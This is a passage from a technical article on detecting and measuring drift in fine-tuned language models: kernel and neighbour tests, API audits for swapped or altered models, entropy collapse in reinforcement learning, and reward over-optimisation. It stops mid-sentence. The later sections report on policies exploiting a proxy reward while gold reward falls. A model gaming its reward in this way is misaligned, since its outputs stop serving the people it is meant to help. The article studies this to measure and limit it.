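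Larger drift is easier to detect but harder to measure. When both distributions are known, Stein's lemma implies that the best test that still catches a fixed share of real changes has a false alarm rate that falls roughly as e^(−n KL(π‖π_ref)), where n is the number of responses. At 10 nats, one response is usually enough, and at 0.02 nats it takes a couple of hundred. But certifying the size of the divergence takes a number of reference responses that grows as e^KL, because of the ln N limit.

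Longer responses also make a change easier to detect but its size harder to measure. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, test whether a particular model wrote a given text, and prove that both error probabilities fall exponentially with the text's length. But as responses get longer, their sequence KL soon exceeds the largest value that samples can certify.

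A detected change is a good reason to rerun evaluations or to ask the provider what happened. It doesn't show which of two models has drifted further, or whether a training run stayed within a KL target. A test that finds no change is informative only if it had high power, meaning a high probability of detecting a change of the size that matters.

### The kernel two-sample test

The most common test of this kind uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, k, which here is any suitable measure of similarity between two responses. Let X and X′ be independent responses from π, and Y and Y′ independent responses from π_ref. Then

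MMD² = average of k(X, X′) + average of k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average of k(X, Y).

If the policies are identical, responses from different samples are on average as similar as responses from the same sample, and the result is zero. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual unbiased estimate, which averages over all pairs of distinct responses and allows samples of unequal size.

In the two-answer example, where fine-tuning moved a 50/50 split to 90/10, let the kernel be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from π match with probability 0.82, two from π_ref with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5, so MMD² is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. *AgentProv* (2026) notes that with this kernel the statistic is the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies, here 0.4² + 0.4².

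An estimate from finite samples is rarely exactly zero, so the test needs a threshold. The permutation method pools the responses, shuffles the labels for which policy produced each one, and recomputes the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real labels give a larger value than 95% of the shuffles, the test finds a difference. When the policies are identical, it wrongly finds one about 5% of the time, whatever the kernel or the dimension.

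With a kernel between 0 and 1, replacing one of n responses in either sample changes the MMD² estimate by at most 4/n, which keeps its error to order 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Estimates of KL divergence have no such bound, because a few responses with extreme log-ratios can dominate them. But MMD² barely depends on how extreme the ratios are. If the kernel is 1 when two responses both have or both lack the opening phrase, and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 1.996 for the policy with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and 2.000 for the one with 20.7.

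In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show that the power of such tests falls polynomially with dimension when the comparison between dimensions is fair. They point out that a statistic can be easy to estimate even when it is hard to tell whether its true value is zero. The estimation error may stay small as dimension grows, but MMD itself can shrink faster than the error.

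Suppose the responses form a Gaussian cloud whose centre moves by half a standard deviation, a true divergence of 0.125 nats in any dimension, and the kernel is a Gaussian bump about as wide as the typical distance between points. By a rough calculation, detecting the change with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate takes about 150 responses from each policy in 16 dimensions and about 900 in 1,024. This sixfold increase matters, but it is far smaller than the 10⁵¹³-fold increases in data discussed for KL estimation. If the centre moves by 4 standard deviations, about 15 responses from each policy are enough in 1,024 dimensions, whereas the nearest-neighbour KL estimate for that change was only half the true value with 1,000.

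### Counting neighbours from the same sample

Neighbours can also be used to test for a change without estimating density. The test pools the two samples, finds each point's k nearest neighbours, and computes the share of those neighbours that come from the point's own sample. *On high-dimensional modifications of some graph-based two-sample tests* (2018) analyses this statistic. If the samples are the same size and come from identical policies, the share is close to one half. If the policies differ, points usually have more neighbours from their own sample. The threshold again comes from shuffling the labels, which takes little computation because the neighbours stay the same. The test doesn't need a value for d, and it can handle repeated answers by breaking ties at random.

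The share has a random error of order 1/√n in any dimension, but this test can also lose its power. In the earlier example in 1,024 dimensions, π's cloud was 10% wider than π_ref's around the same centre. Two points from π are typically 49.8 apart, two from π_ref 45.3, and one from each 47.6. Almost every point in both samples therefore has reference points as its nearest neighbours. The share is close to 100% for reference points and 0% for points from π, which averages to one half, so the test detects no difference even though the two clouds are easy to tell apart.

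The problem also occurs in less extreme dimensions. *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (2025) proves that the power of the one-sided test can tend to zero for some directions of change as the sample grows. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a modification by Mondal and colleagues (2015) that deals with the example above. The modified test compares each sample's share with its expected value separately, then combines the absolute or squared differences so that they can't cancel.

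### Classifier-based density ratios

A classifier can serve as a test and, in principle, as a KL estimator. It is trained on equal numbers of labelled responses from π and π_ref to give the probability c that a response came from π. If c is accurate, the odds c/(1 − c) equal π/π_ref, so averaging the log-odds over fresh responses from π estimates KL(π‖π_ref). In the two-answer example, a perfect classifier gives c = 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for A and c = 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for B. The odds are 1.8 and 0.2, and the average of their logarithms under π is the correct 0.37 nats.

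Estimating the divergence from a classifier's log-odds works while the two sets of samples overlap. When some rule separates them perfectly, making the log-odds more extreme always lowers the training loss, so they grow without limit. The estimate then depends on when training stopped or how strongly the software penalizes large weights, and hardly at all on the divergence.

When drift is large, a classifier is likely to separate the two policies' samples perfectly. At 10 nats, a sample of 5,000 reference responses may contain nothing like a typical response from π. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all of 500 held-out responses from each policy. With 95% confidence, its error rate is below 0.74% on each policy's responses, which implies a divergence of at least 4.8 nats, but the true value could be 5 nats or 500. The classifier variant of MAUVE avoids this problem because it compares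 each policy with a mixture of the two, which limits the density ratio.

Separation can also occur without any drift. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier with 1,024 coordinates has about an 87% chance of perfectly separating 1,000 responses from each of two identical policies. Accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence of drift, but accuracy on held-out responses is a sound test for it. If the policies were identical, a classifier would get 120 or more of 200 held-out responses right only about 0.3% of the time.

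### Audits of models behind an API

Auditors have used such tests on commercial services, mostly to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD with a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. The test compares responses only with others to the same prompt, which avoids the errors that come from pooling prompts. The changes to be detected were quantization and watermarking, which biases word choice so that software can later recognize the text. With 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten 50-token responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. A kernel that required exact matches did worse.

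The same test also detected fine-tuning. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, the test's power exceeded 50% after one pass through the data, or 42 training steps. This held even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor may not need to guess what the new training was about. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit.

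Their statistic also measures the size of a change, in a sense. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the published weights, about the same distance from them as GPT-3.5 Turbo. That comparison is useful, but it holds for one kernel and one set of prompts, and there is no way to convert 0.03 to nats.

An auditor who has the weights of the advertised model can use a more sensitive test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, request one response to each of 100 prompts from the API and generate 100 responses to each prompt with a local copy of the advertised model. They score every response by how highly the advertised model ranks its tokens. If the served model is genuine, its response's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the 100 local scores.

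This test detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, harmless or harmful, within the first pass through the data. The training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. None of the tests that Zhu and colleagues compared could reliably detect 8-bit quantization of Gemma or Mistral models. They found that the MMD test rejected one provider's Mistral model every time, mainly because the provider's software dropped the space at the start of each response. Restoring the space cut the rejection rate to 21%, so most rejections were due to a real difference in formatting rather than drift.

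Much smaller changes can be detected with the right prompts or a little more access. Chauvin and colleagues tested their log-probability method on 290 altered versions of five open models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. They measured AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their method used the log-probabilities of a single output token and had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. All the methods detected LoRA changes poorly, probably because many of those variants had far less training than the ones Zhu and colleagues detected.

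*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only output text. It relies on prompts for which a model at temperature zero alternates between two equally likely first tokens. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The test takes 50 reference responses to each of five prompts, then three new ones per prompt at each check. With only three draws, an unchanged model would give the same token every time on a quarter of prompts, but averaging over five prompts helps.

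The method's AUC was 0.9 overall and 0.87 for one step of fine-tuning, compared with 0.61 for the MMD test at a similar cost. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. A provider's changelog confirmed one of them, a switch to an entirely different model.

The sensitivity comes from choosing prompts on which the smallest change is visible, so a detection indicates almost nothing about drift on ordinary prompts. As in the earlier case of a removed answer, if π no longer produces one of the two tokens, KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite, however little the weights have changed.

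Swapping in a completely different model is much easier to detect. *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints models by the limits of their knowledge, detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions it tested across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 controls.

False alarms are harder to control when honest providers use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that choose their own temperature, system prompt and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them, so the thresholds have to allow for all the legitimate settings. With such thresholds and 200 requests, both the MMD test and the rank test had zero power to detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model.

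That study's method scores each response under the advertised model, adjusts for one overall temperature, and counts the responses that still look abnormal. Its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rates were at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints. But in one setting, where some answers came from the model's previous release on the developer's own platform, it never detected a 10% share of these answers and detected a 25% share only 7% of the time.

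Detecting a change, even with certainty, doesn't identify its cause. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that it is impossible to tell from outputs alone whether a model's weights have changed or only the software around them. The software can change the next-token distribution from P to Q by adding log(Q/P) to each token's score before sampling, provided that P gives some probability to every token that Q does.

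### Monitoring embedded responses over time

A drift monitor repeats such a test on a schedule. A simple version keeps a fixed sample of embedded responses, embeds each week's new responses with the same encoder, and compares the two samples with a kernel, neighbour or classifier test. The prompts should be the same every week, because otherwise a change in what users ask about may raise an alarm even if the model is unchanged.

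Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives the example of a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate, which has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test instead controls the error rate over the whole period. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents one with an adjustable tolerance for changes too small to matter. It detected changes in toxicity and translation quality using hundreds of prompts. The tolerance makes a positive result more useful than one showing only that the models differ, but the result applies only to the behaviour being scored.

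### Estimating KL over a few categories

Sorting texts into a few categories makes it possible to measure a divergence as well as detect one. Ba simulates a banking chatbot that sorts customers' requests into five types, with 5,000 requests in each of two weeks. The same calculation would also work for a model's responses.

| Type of request | First week | Second week | Contribution to KL(first‖second), nats |
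|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 25% | 33% | −0.069 |
| Block card | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Transfer | 20% | 18% | 0.021 |
| Billing | 18% | 15% | 0.033 |
| Other | 15% | 12% | 0.033 |

The total is 0.018 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.025. The likelihood-ratio test for any difference gives a statistic of 90, far above its threshold of 9.5. A common industrial rule classifies the shift as "little change" because the KL divergences in the two directions add up to less than 0.10. Ba calls the rule misleading, but the two results are compatible because a test can detect a small shift with high confidence.

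Here too, detecting a shift takes less data than measuring it. Ba calculates that measuring a shift of 0.015 nats precisely enough for the interval to exclude zero 90% of the time takes about 2,400 requests in the second sample. By a standard power calculation, the likelihood-ratio test would need only about 570 to detect the same shift equally often.

The divergence can be estimated because every category contains hundreds of examples. With 5,000 observations, the standard error of each share is at most 0.7 percentage points. The observed frequencies overstate the divergence by roughly (r − 1)/n nats, where r is the number of categories and n is the number of observations in each sample. For five categories this is 0.0008 nats, which is negligible beside 0.018. An empty category would still make the estimate infinite or undefined, and Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence when some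 categories are rare.

As with clustering, any change within a category goes undetected, so the choice of categories matters more than the choice of estimator. An auditor worried about harmful answers can make them a category. If harmful answers rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100, samples of 5,000 would typically contain 5 before and 50 after. That difference is easy to see, even though the divergence is only 0.014 nats. Adding many more categories to catch other changes would bring the bias back. The 0.1 nats of bias mentioned earlier for 500 clusters is more than five times the shift in the chatbot example.

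## Entropy as a measure of lost variety, and how it differs from drift

Fine-tuning often makes a model's responses less varied, and developers usually track this with entropy. Entropy describes a single model, so it can be estimated without the reference policy. But it doesn't measure drift, because a model can move far from its reference without losing any variety, or lose most of its variety while KL(π‖π_ref) stays small.

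### Entropy loss and KL divergence

| Reference policy → fine-tuned policy | Entropy lost, nats | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A and B at 90/10 → 10/90 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Answers A and B at 90/10 → 50/50 | −0.37 | 0.51 |
| Eight equally likely answers → four of them, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A stock answer half the time, otherwise one of a million others → always the stock answer | 7.60 | 0.69 |

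The first policy has reversed its preference but is exactly as predictable as before. The second has drifted by becoming more varied. In the third case, both figures are ln 2. In the fourth, the policy has lost all its variety, but the divergence is again only ln 2 because the reference policy already gave the stock answer half the time.

KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so it splits into two parts:

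KL(π‖π_ref) = [H(π_ref) − H(π)] + [H(π, π_ref) − H(π_ref)]

The first bracket is the entropy lost. The second is positive if π shifts probability towards responses that were unlikely under the reference policy, and negative if it shifts probability towards likely ones. It is zero when all responses are equally likely under the reference policy, as in the third example. Because the second bracket can have either sign, the entropy loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the divergence.

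### Token entropy

With log-probability access, the usual measure is the entropy of the next token given the prefix:

Hₙ = −Σ π(v | prefix) ln π(v | prefix)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a list of the 20 likeliest tokens from an API isn't enough. Adding Hₙ over all positions in a sampled response gives an unbiased estimate of the entropy of whole responses, even with one response per prompt. Training logs normally report the average per token.

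Token entropy counts every difference in wording as variety. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compare a model that names various cities when asked for the capital of France with one that gives the right answer in various phrasings. The two can have similar entropies, although only the first is uncertain about the answer.

### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, ignores differences in wording. The user samples n answers to a prompt, and a second model judges whether each pair of answers imply each other. Answers that do so go into the same cluster. If cluster c contains n_c answers, the sample-only version is

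−Σ (n_c/n) ln(n_c/n).

A version that uses log-probabilities replaces each cluster's share with the total probability of its sampled answers, rescaled so that the totals sum to one across clusters.

Most studies use ten answers per prompt. The entropy estimate then can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and is usually too low because the sample misses rare meanings. In the eight-answer example, the true entropy falls from 2.08 to 1.39 nats, a loss of 0.69. With ten samples from each policy, the estimates average 1.66 and 1.22, so the measured loss is only 0.44 nats. Using the same sample size for both policies doesn't cancel the bias, because the bias is larger for the more varied policy.

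McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this bias and tried to correct it by estimating how many distinct meanings a model could produce. They relied partly on a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If k meanings appear in n answers and f of those meanings appear only once, the estimated total is kn/(n − f). For example, if ten answers contain six meanings and four of those meanings appear only once, the estimated total is ten. The formula fails when every answer has its own meaning, so they combined it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers imply each other. They then used the combined estimate to adjust the entropy for meanings the sample had missed.

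The tests covered five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, and compared estimates from ten answers with semantic entropy computed from 100 answers and their probabilities. The correction gave the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. The typical error therefore fell from about 1.3–1.4 nats to 0.8–0.9, which is still large. The 100-answer entropy is probably a little low too, since even 100 answers can miss some meanings.

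With ten answers, the version that uses the probabilities underestimated the entropy about as much as simple counting did, because it also includes only the meanings that appear in the sample.

Agent research has the same problem. *ENVS* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, estimates the entropy of actions from eight samples in each of 54 situations, so no estimate can exceed 3 bits. Its method raised entropy above the original policy's, while a reinforcement learning method lowered it. That order is plausible, but the measured gaps are probably smaller than the true ones.

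### Entropy from similarities between responses

Clustering treats two answers as either equivalent or completely different. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, point out that longer answers tend to fall into separate clusters. When all of them do, the sample-only estimate is ln n whatever the answers are. Their semantic nearest-neighbour entropy avoids clusters:

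−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

Here f is the similarity of two answers, such as their word overlap or the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and τ sets how much the closest answers dominate. The method needs only text and a similarity function. It resembles a nearest-neighbour entropy estimate because the inner sum depends most on the closest answers. But it has no term for volume or dimension, so its value isn't an entropy in nats.

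The score also depends heavily on the number of answers. With τ = 1 and similarities between 0 and 1, ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten with nothing in common score −2.46. Thirty answers with nothing in common score −3.46, so they appear less varied than ten identical ones. Adding ln n to the score would remove most of this effect.

Kernel language entropy, from Nikitin and colleagues, arranges the similarities between n responses in a matrix K, scaled so that its eigenvalues λᵢ sum to one, and computes

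−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ.

If the responses are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the result is ln n. If they are all identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the result is zero. The measure can distinguish two models whose answers form the same number and sizes of clusters when one model's clusters are closer in meaning.

Their recommended version uses a model to judge how far the responses in each pair imply each other, then links the responses in a graph weighted by those judgements. It derives K from the graph with a heat kernel, which models heat spreading along the links for a set time, t. Sampling more responses can make an unchanged model look less varied. With the weights and t = 0.3 that McCabe and colleagues used, ten responses that neither imply nor contradict each other score 1.30 nats, but twenty score 0.32, because each response has more links through which heat can spread.

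The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, uses the same entropy but takes its exponential:

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are now the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by n, and each response has similarity 1 to itself. The score runs from 1 to n and gives the effective number of distinct responses. Two responses score 2 if their similarity is 0, 1.75 if it is 0.5, and 1.22 if it is 0.9. The user needs only embeddings and a suitable similarity function.

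Ten responses can't have a Vendi Score above 10, however varied the model is. The entropy behind the score is also too low on average in any finite sample, because it is a concave function of the matrix. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the entropy's error shrinks as 1/√n, but Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that convergence can be slow in practice. For images embedded in 768 dimensions, the score had almost settled at 5,000 samples with cosine similarity, but was still growing at 20,000 with a Gaussian kernel. A variant that uses the squares of the eigenvalues has an error of order 1/√n for every kernel, and it nearly settled with fewer than 10,000 samples.

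The semantic and kernel entropies were designed to flag wrong answers, and published comparisons mostly test them on that task. Nguyen and colleagues found that their measure beat kernel language entropy, while McCabe and colleagues ranked the same measure sixth of eleven methods, behind kernel language entropy. Neither result shows which of the two better measures a loss of variety.

### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

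The best evidence that fine-tuning reduces variety comes from reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, token entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains, as a 2025 summary of the paper reports. Test performance R followed entropy H closely:

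R = −a eᴴ + b

The constants a and b are fitted to each model. If the formula holds, performance can't rise above b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to a covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, which is positive when the token belongs to a response that scored above average. If the tokens a policy already favours tend to have a positive advantage, training makes them even more likely and entropy drops. Jin, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and was 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage.

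They also found that models could improve without losing much entropy. The table gives average scores on five sets of mathematics problems, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | Token entropy | Average score | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
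| Entropy bonus applied below the starting level | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Looser limit on raising a token's probability | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Only zero or negative advantages | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The trained models' entropies differ by a factor of almost 50, but their average scores are within three percentage points of each other. Cui and colleagues' formula therefore seems to describe runs in which nobody controls the entropy, rather than a general need to lose entropy in order to improve. Low entropy was still associated with less varied responses and, in this table, with fewer problems solved at least once.

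The run with the entropy bonus also shows why entropy can't measure drift. Its entropy ended near the starting level, but its average score more than doubled. The change in the share of right answers alone implies a divergence of at least 0.16 nats per response, and the true figure is probably much higher. The word "collapse" can also be misleading, because if the entropies are in nats, 0.018 per token adds up to about 18 nats over 1,000 tokens, as much as an even choice among 60 million responses.

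A KL penalty subtracts β KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward. This adds βH(π) to the objective, which favours variety, but also subtracts βH(π, π_ref), which favours responses that the reference policy already gave often. Evidence is mixed on whether the penalty preserves entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that it does, but Cui and colleagues found it ineffective. They instead applied a penalty only to the tokens that contributed most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method, this kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. Average scores rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

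Later studies report further losses of variety. In *BODHI* (2026), models from four families had less variety of meaning after reinforcement learning than models trained to imitate another model's answers, with the same number of samples. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how the loss can reinforce itself. A model with too much earlier training on example answers gave nearly identical responses within each group of eight. The responses in a group all earned the same reward, which gave GRPO almost no training signal, and the model's success rate on a single attempt fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200.

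Falling entropy isn't always a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, notes that entropy should decline as a policy becomes confident in useful behaviour. Its remedy, used only after progress has stalled, is to return to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

Rising entropy can also be a warning. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied runs of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B in which the reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed low. In all four combinations of model and dataset, token entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed. They predicted each token's effect on entropy with a first-order formula, building on Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language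 Models*. Discarding the updates predicted to raise entropy most kept all four runs stable. Also discarding the updates predicted to lower entropy most made the reward collapse earlier, in one case at about step 250 instead of step 500. These interventions make it more credible that entropy plays a causal role in the collapse, although YSS and colleagues deliberately chose settings prone to collapse.

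### Comparing neighbour-based entropies

Someone who has only the text of the responses can embed them and apply the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator. With few samples, the resulting value means little on its own. For ten points from a Gaussian cloud in 1,024 dimensions, a leading-order calculation puts the estimate more than 300 nats too high.

The difference between two estimates can be much more accurate than either estimate alone. If fine-tuning makes the whole cloud 10% narrower, every distance shrinks by 10%, and the estimate falls by 1,024 × ln(1/0.9), or 108 nats. This equals the true loss of entropy, because the bias is the same before and after. For the bias to cancel, both estimates must use the same encoder, since another one would change the distances, and the same sample size, since neighbours are closer in larger samples.

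The prompts must also be the same, and response length and sampling settings should stay fixed. It is best to estimate the entropy for each prompt and then average the estimates, because a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt would still look varied if its answers to 500 prompts were pooled.

Even then, the bias cancels fully only if the cloud of responses keeps its shape. If the responses come to vary in fewer directions, the bias changes, and the result is at best a rough guide to how much variety was lost. The estimator also fails on repeated answers, which are most common when a model has lost the most variety. The Vendi score and semantic nearest-neighbour entropy can handle repeats.

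In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) judged such measures only by whether they ranked datasets correctly. They compared 21 embedding-based measures on simulated points and Wikipedia text, varying the number of topics, how evenly texts were spread across them, and how different the topics were. The most common measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several others on all three. Every dataset had 10,000 items, so the results don't show that any measure would work with ten responses per prompt.

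Comparisons between different sources of text are riskier. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, estimated 0.62 bits per word for essays by 18 models and 0.72 for written American English. But some of the study's other estimates were negative, which is impossible for the entropy of text. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 also made little difference to the estimates, although a higher temperature should increase the variety of the next token.

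Subtracting two neighbour-based entropy estimates doesn't give a KL divergence, even if both are exact. When the Gaussian cloud becomes 10% narrower, the entropy loss is 108 nats but the divergence is only 10.6. When the centre moves and the shape stays the same, the entropy loss is zero however large the divergence. The divergence also depends on the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), and estimating that requires the distances from π's responses to the reference responses.

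## Whether KL divergence tracks over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward, the learned score that training optimises, keeps rising while the gold reward, the standard the proxy is meant to represent, stalls or falls. The definition of KL(π‖π_ref) includes neither reward, so even an exact value can't reveal over-optimisation by itself. Within a single training method, gold reward often changes predictably with KL, so KL could still serve as a gauge, but the KL at which gold reward peaks depends on the method, the reward model and the data.

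### Gold reward at a given KL

The main evidence comes from the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

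They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any weights. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

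R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and reward model, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. Gold reward peaks at a KL of (α/(2β))² for best-of-n and at e^(2(α/β − 1)) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They don't expect the reinforcement learning formula to hold for very small divergences, because its slope is infinite at zero. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which raises the peak in gold reward and moves it to a larger KL. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at which gold reward peaked.

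Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and it also over-optimised at a higher KL. The same KL could therefore be past the peak for best-of-n and well short of it for reinforcement learning. KL also grows differently in the two methods, roughly as ln n in best-of-n and roughly as the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

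Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, but didn't improve the gold reward reached at a given KL. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was nearly four times as high, but its gold score was −0.34.

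### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n has one advantage for this kind of study, which is that nobody has to estimate its divergence. The standard expression is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. To derive it, rank the reference policy's responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. One random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over that density is the formula.

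The derivation of the best-of-n formula assumes that no two responses have the same reward and that each response has a negligible probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that without the second assumption the formula is only an upper bound. If the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often and A has the higher reward, best-of-n returns B with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

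They also show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, the error is below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above 5 × 10⁻⁹. This condition is usually easy to meet for long open-ended responses, but not for short answers.

Ties in the reward can also limit the divergence. If a program accepts half of the reference policy's responses and best-of-n returns any accepted one, the result is the reference policy with the rejected responses filtered out. The divergence is again at most ln 2, however long and varied the responses are.

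The direction of the divergence also makes a large difference. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − ln n as the corresponding bound on KL(π_ref‖π). At n = 1,000, this bound is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for the more usual KL(π‖π_ref).

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct alignment methods such as DPO have no explicit proxy reward to over-optimise, but quality still falls when the model moves too far from its reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods at seven penalty strengths each. Their gold standard was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones.

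This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under weak penalties, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and got worse as training continued and KL grew. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. These data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its exact form.

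The point at which the decline began varied a lot. The smallest model reached a much higher KL under the same penalties and began to deteriorate almost at once. The largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data covering so few of the possible responses. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first over the second and the other favouring the second over the first. DPO's loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between those two responses and for one that always gives the third, which appears in neither comparison.

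### How far the preference data can support optimisation

If the proxy's mistakes come from limited data, more data should allow a larger divergence before gold reward peaks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, posted in September 2026, derive how much larger. In their model, every response has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy can learn from M pairwise comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward is at most

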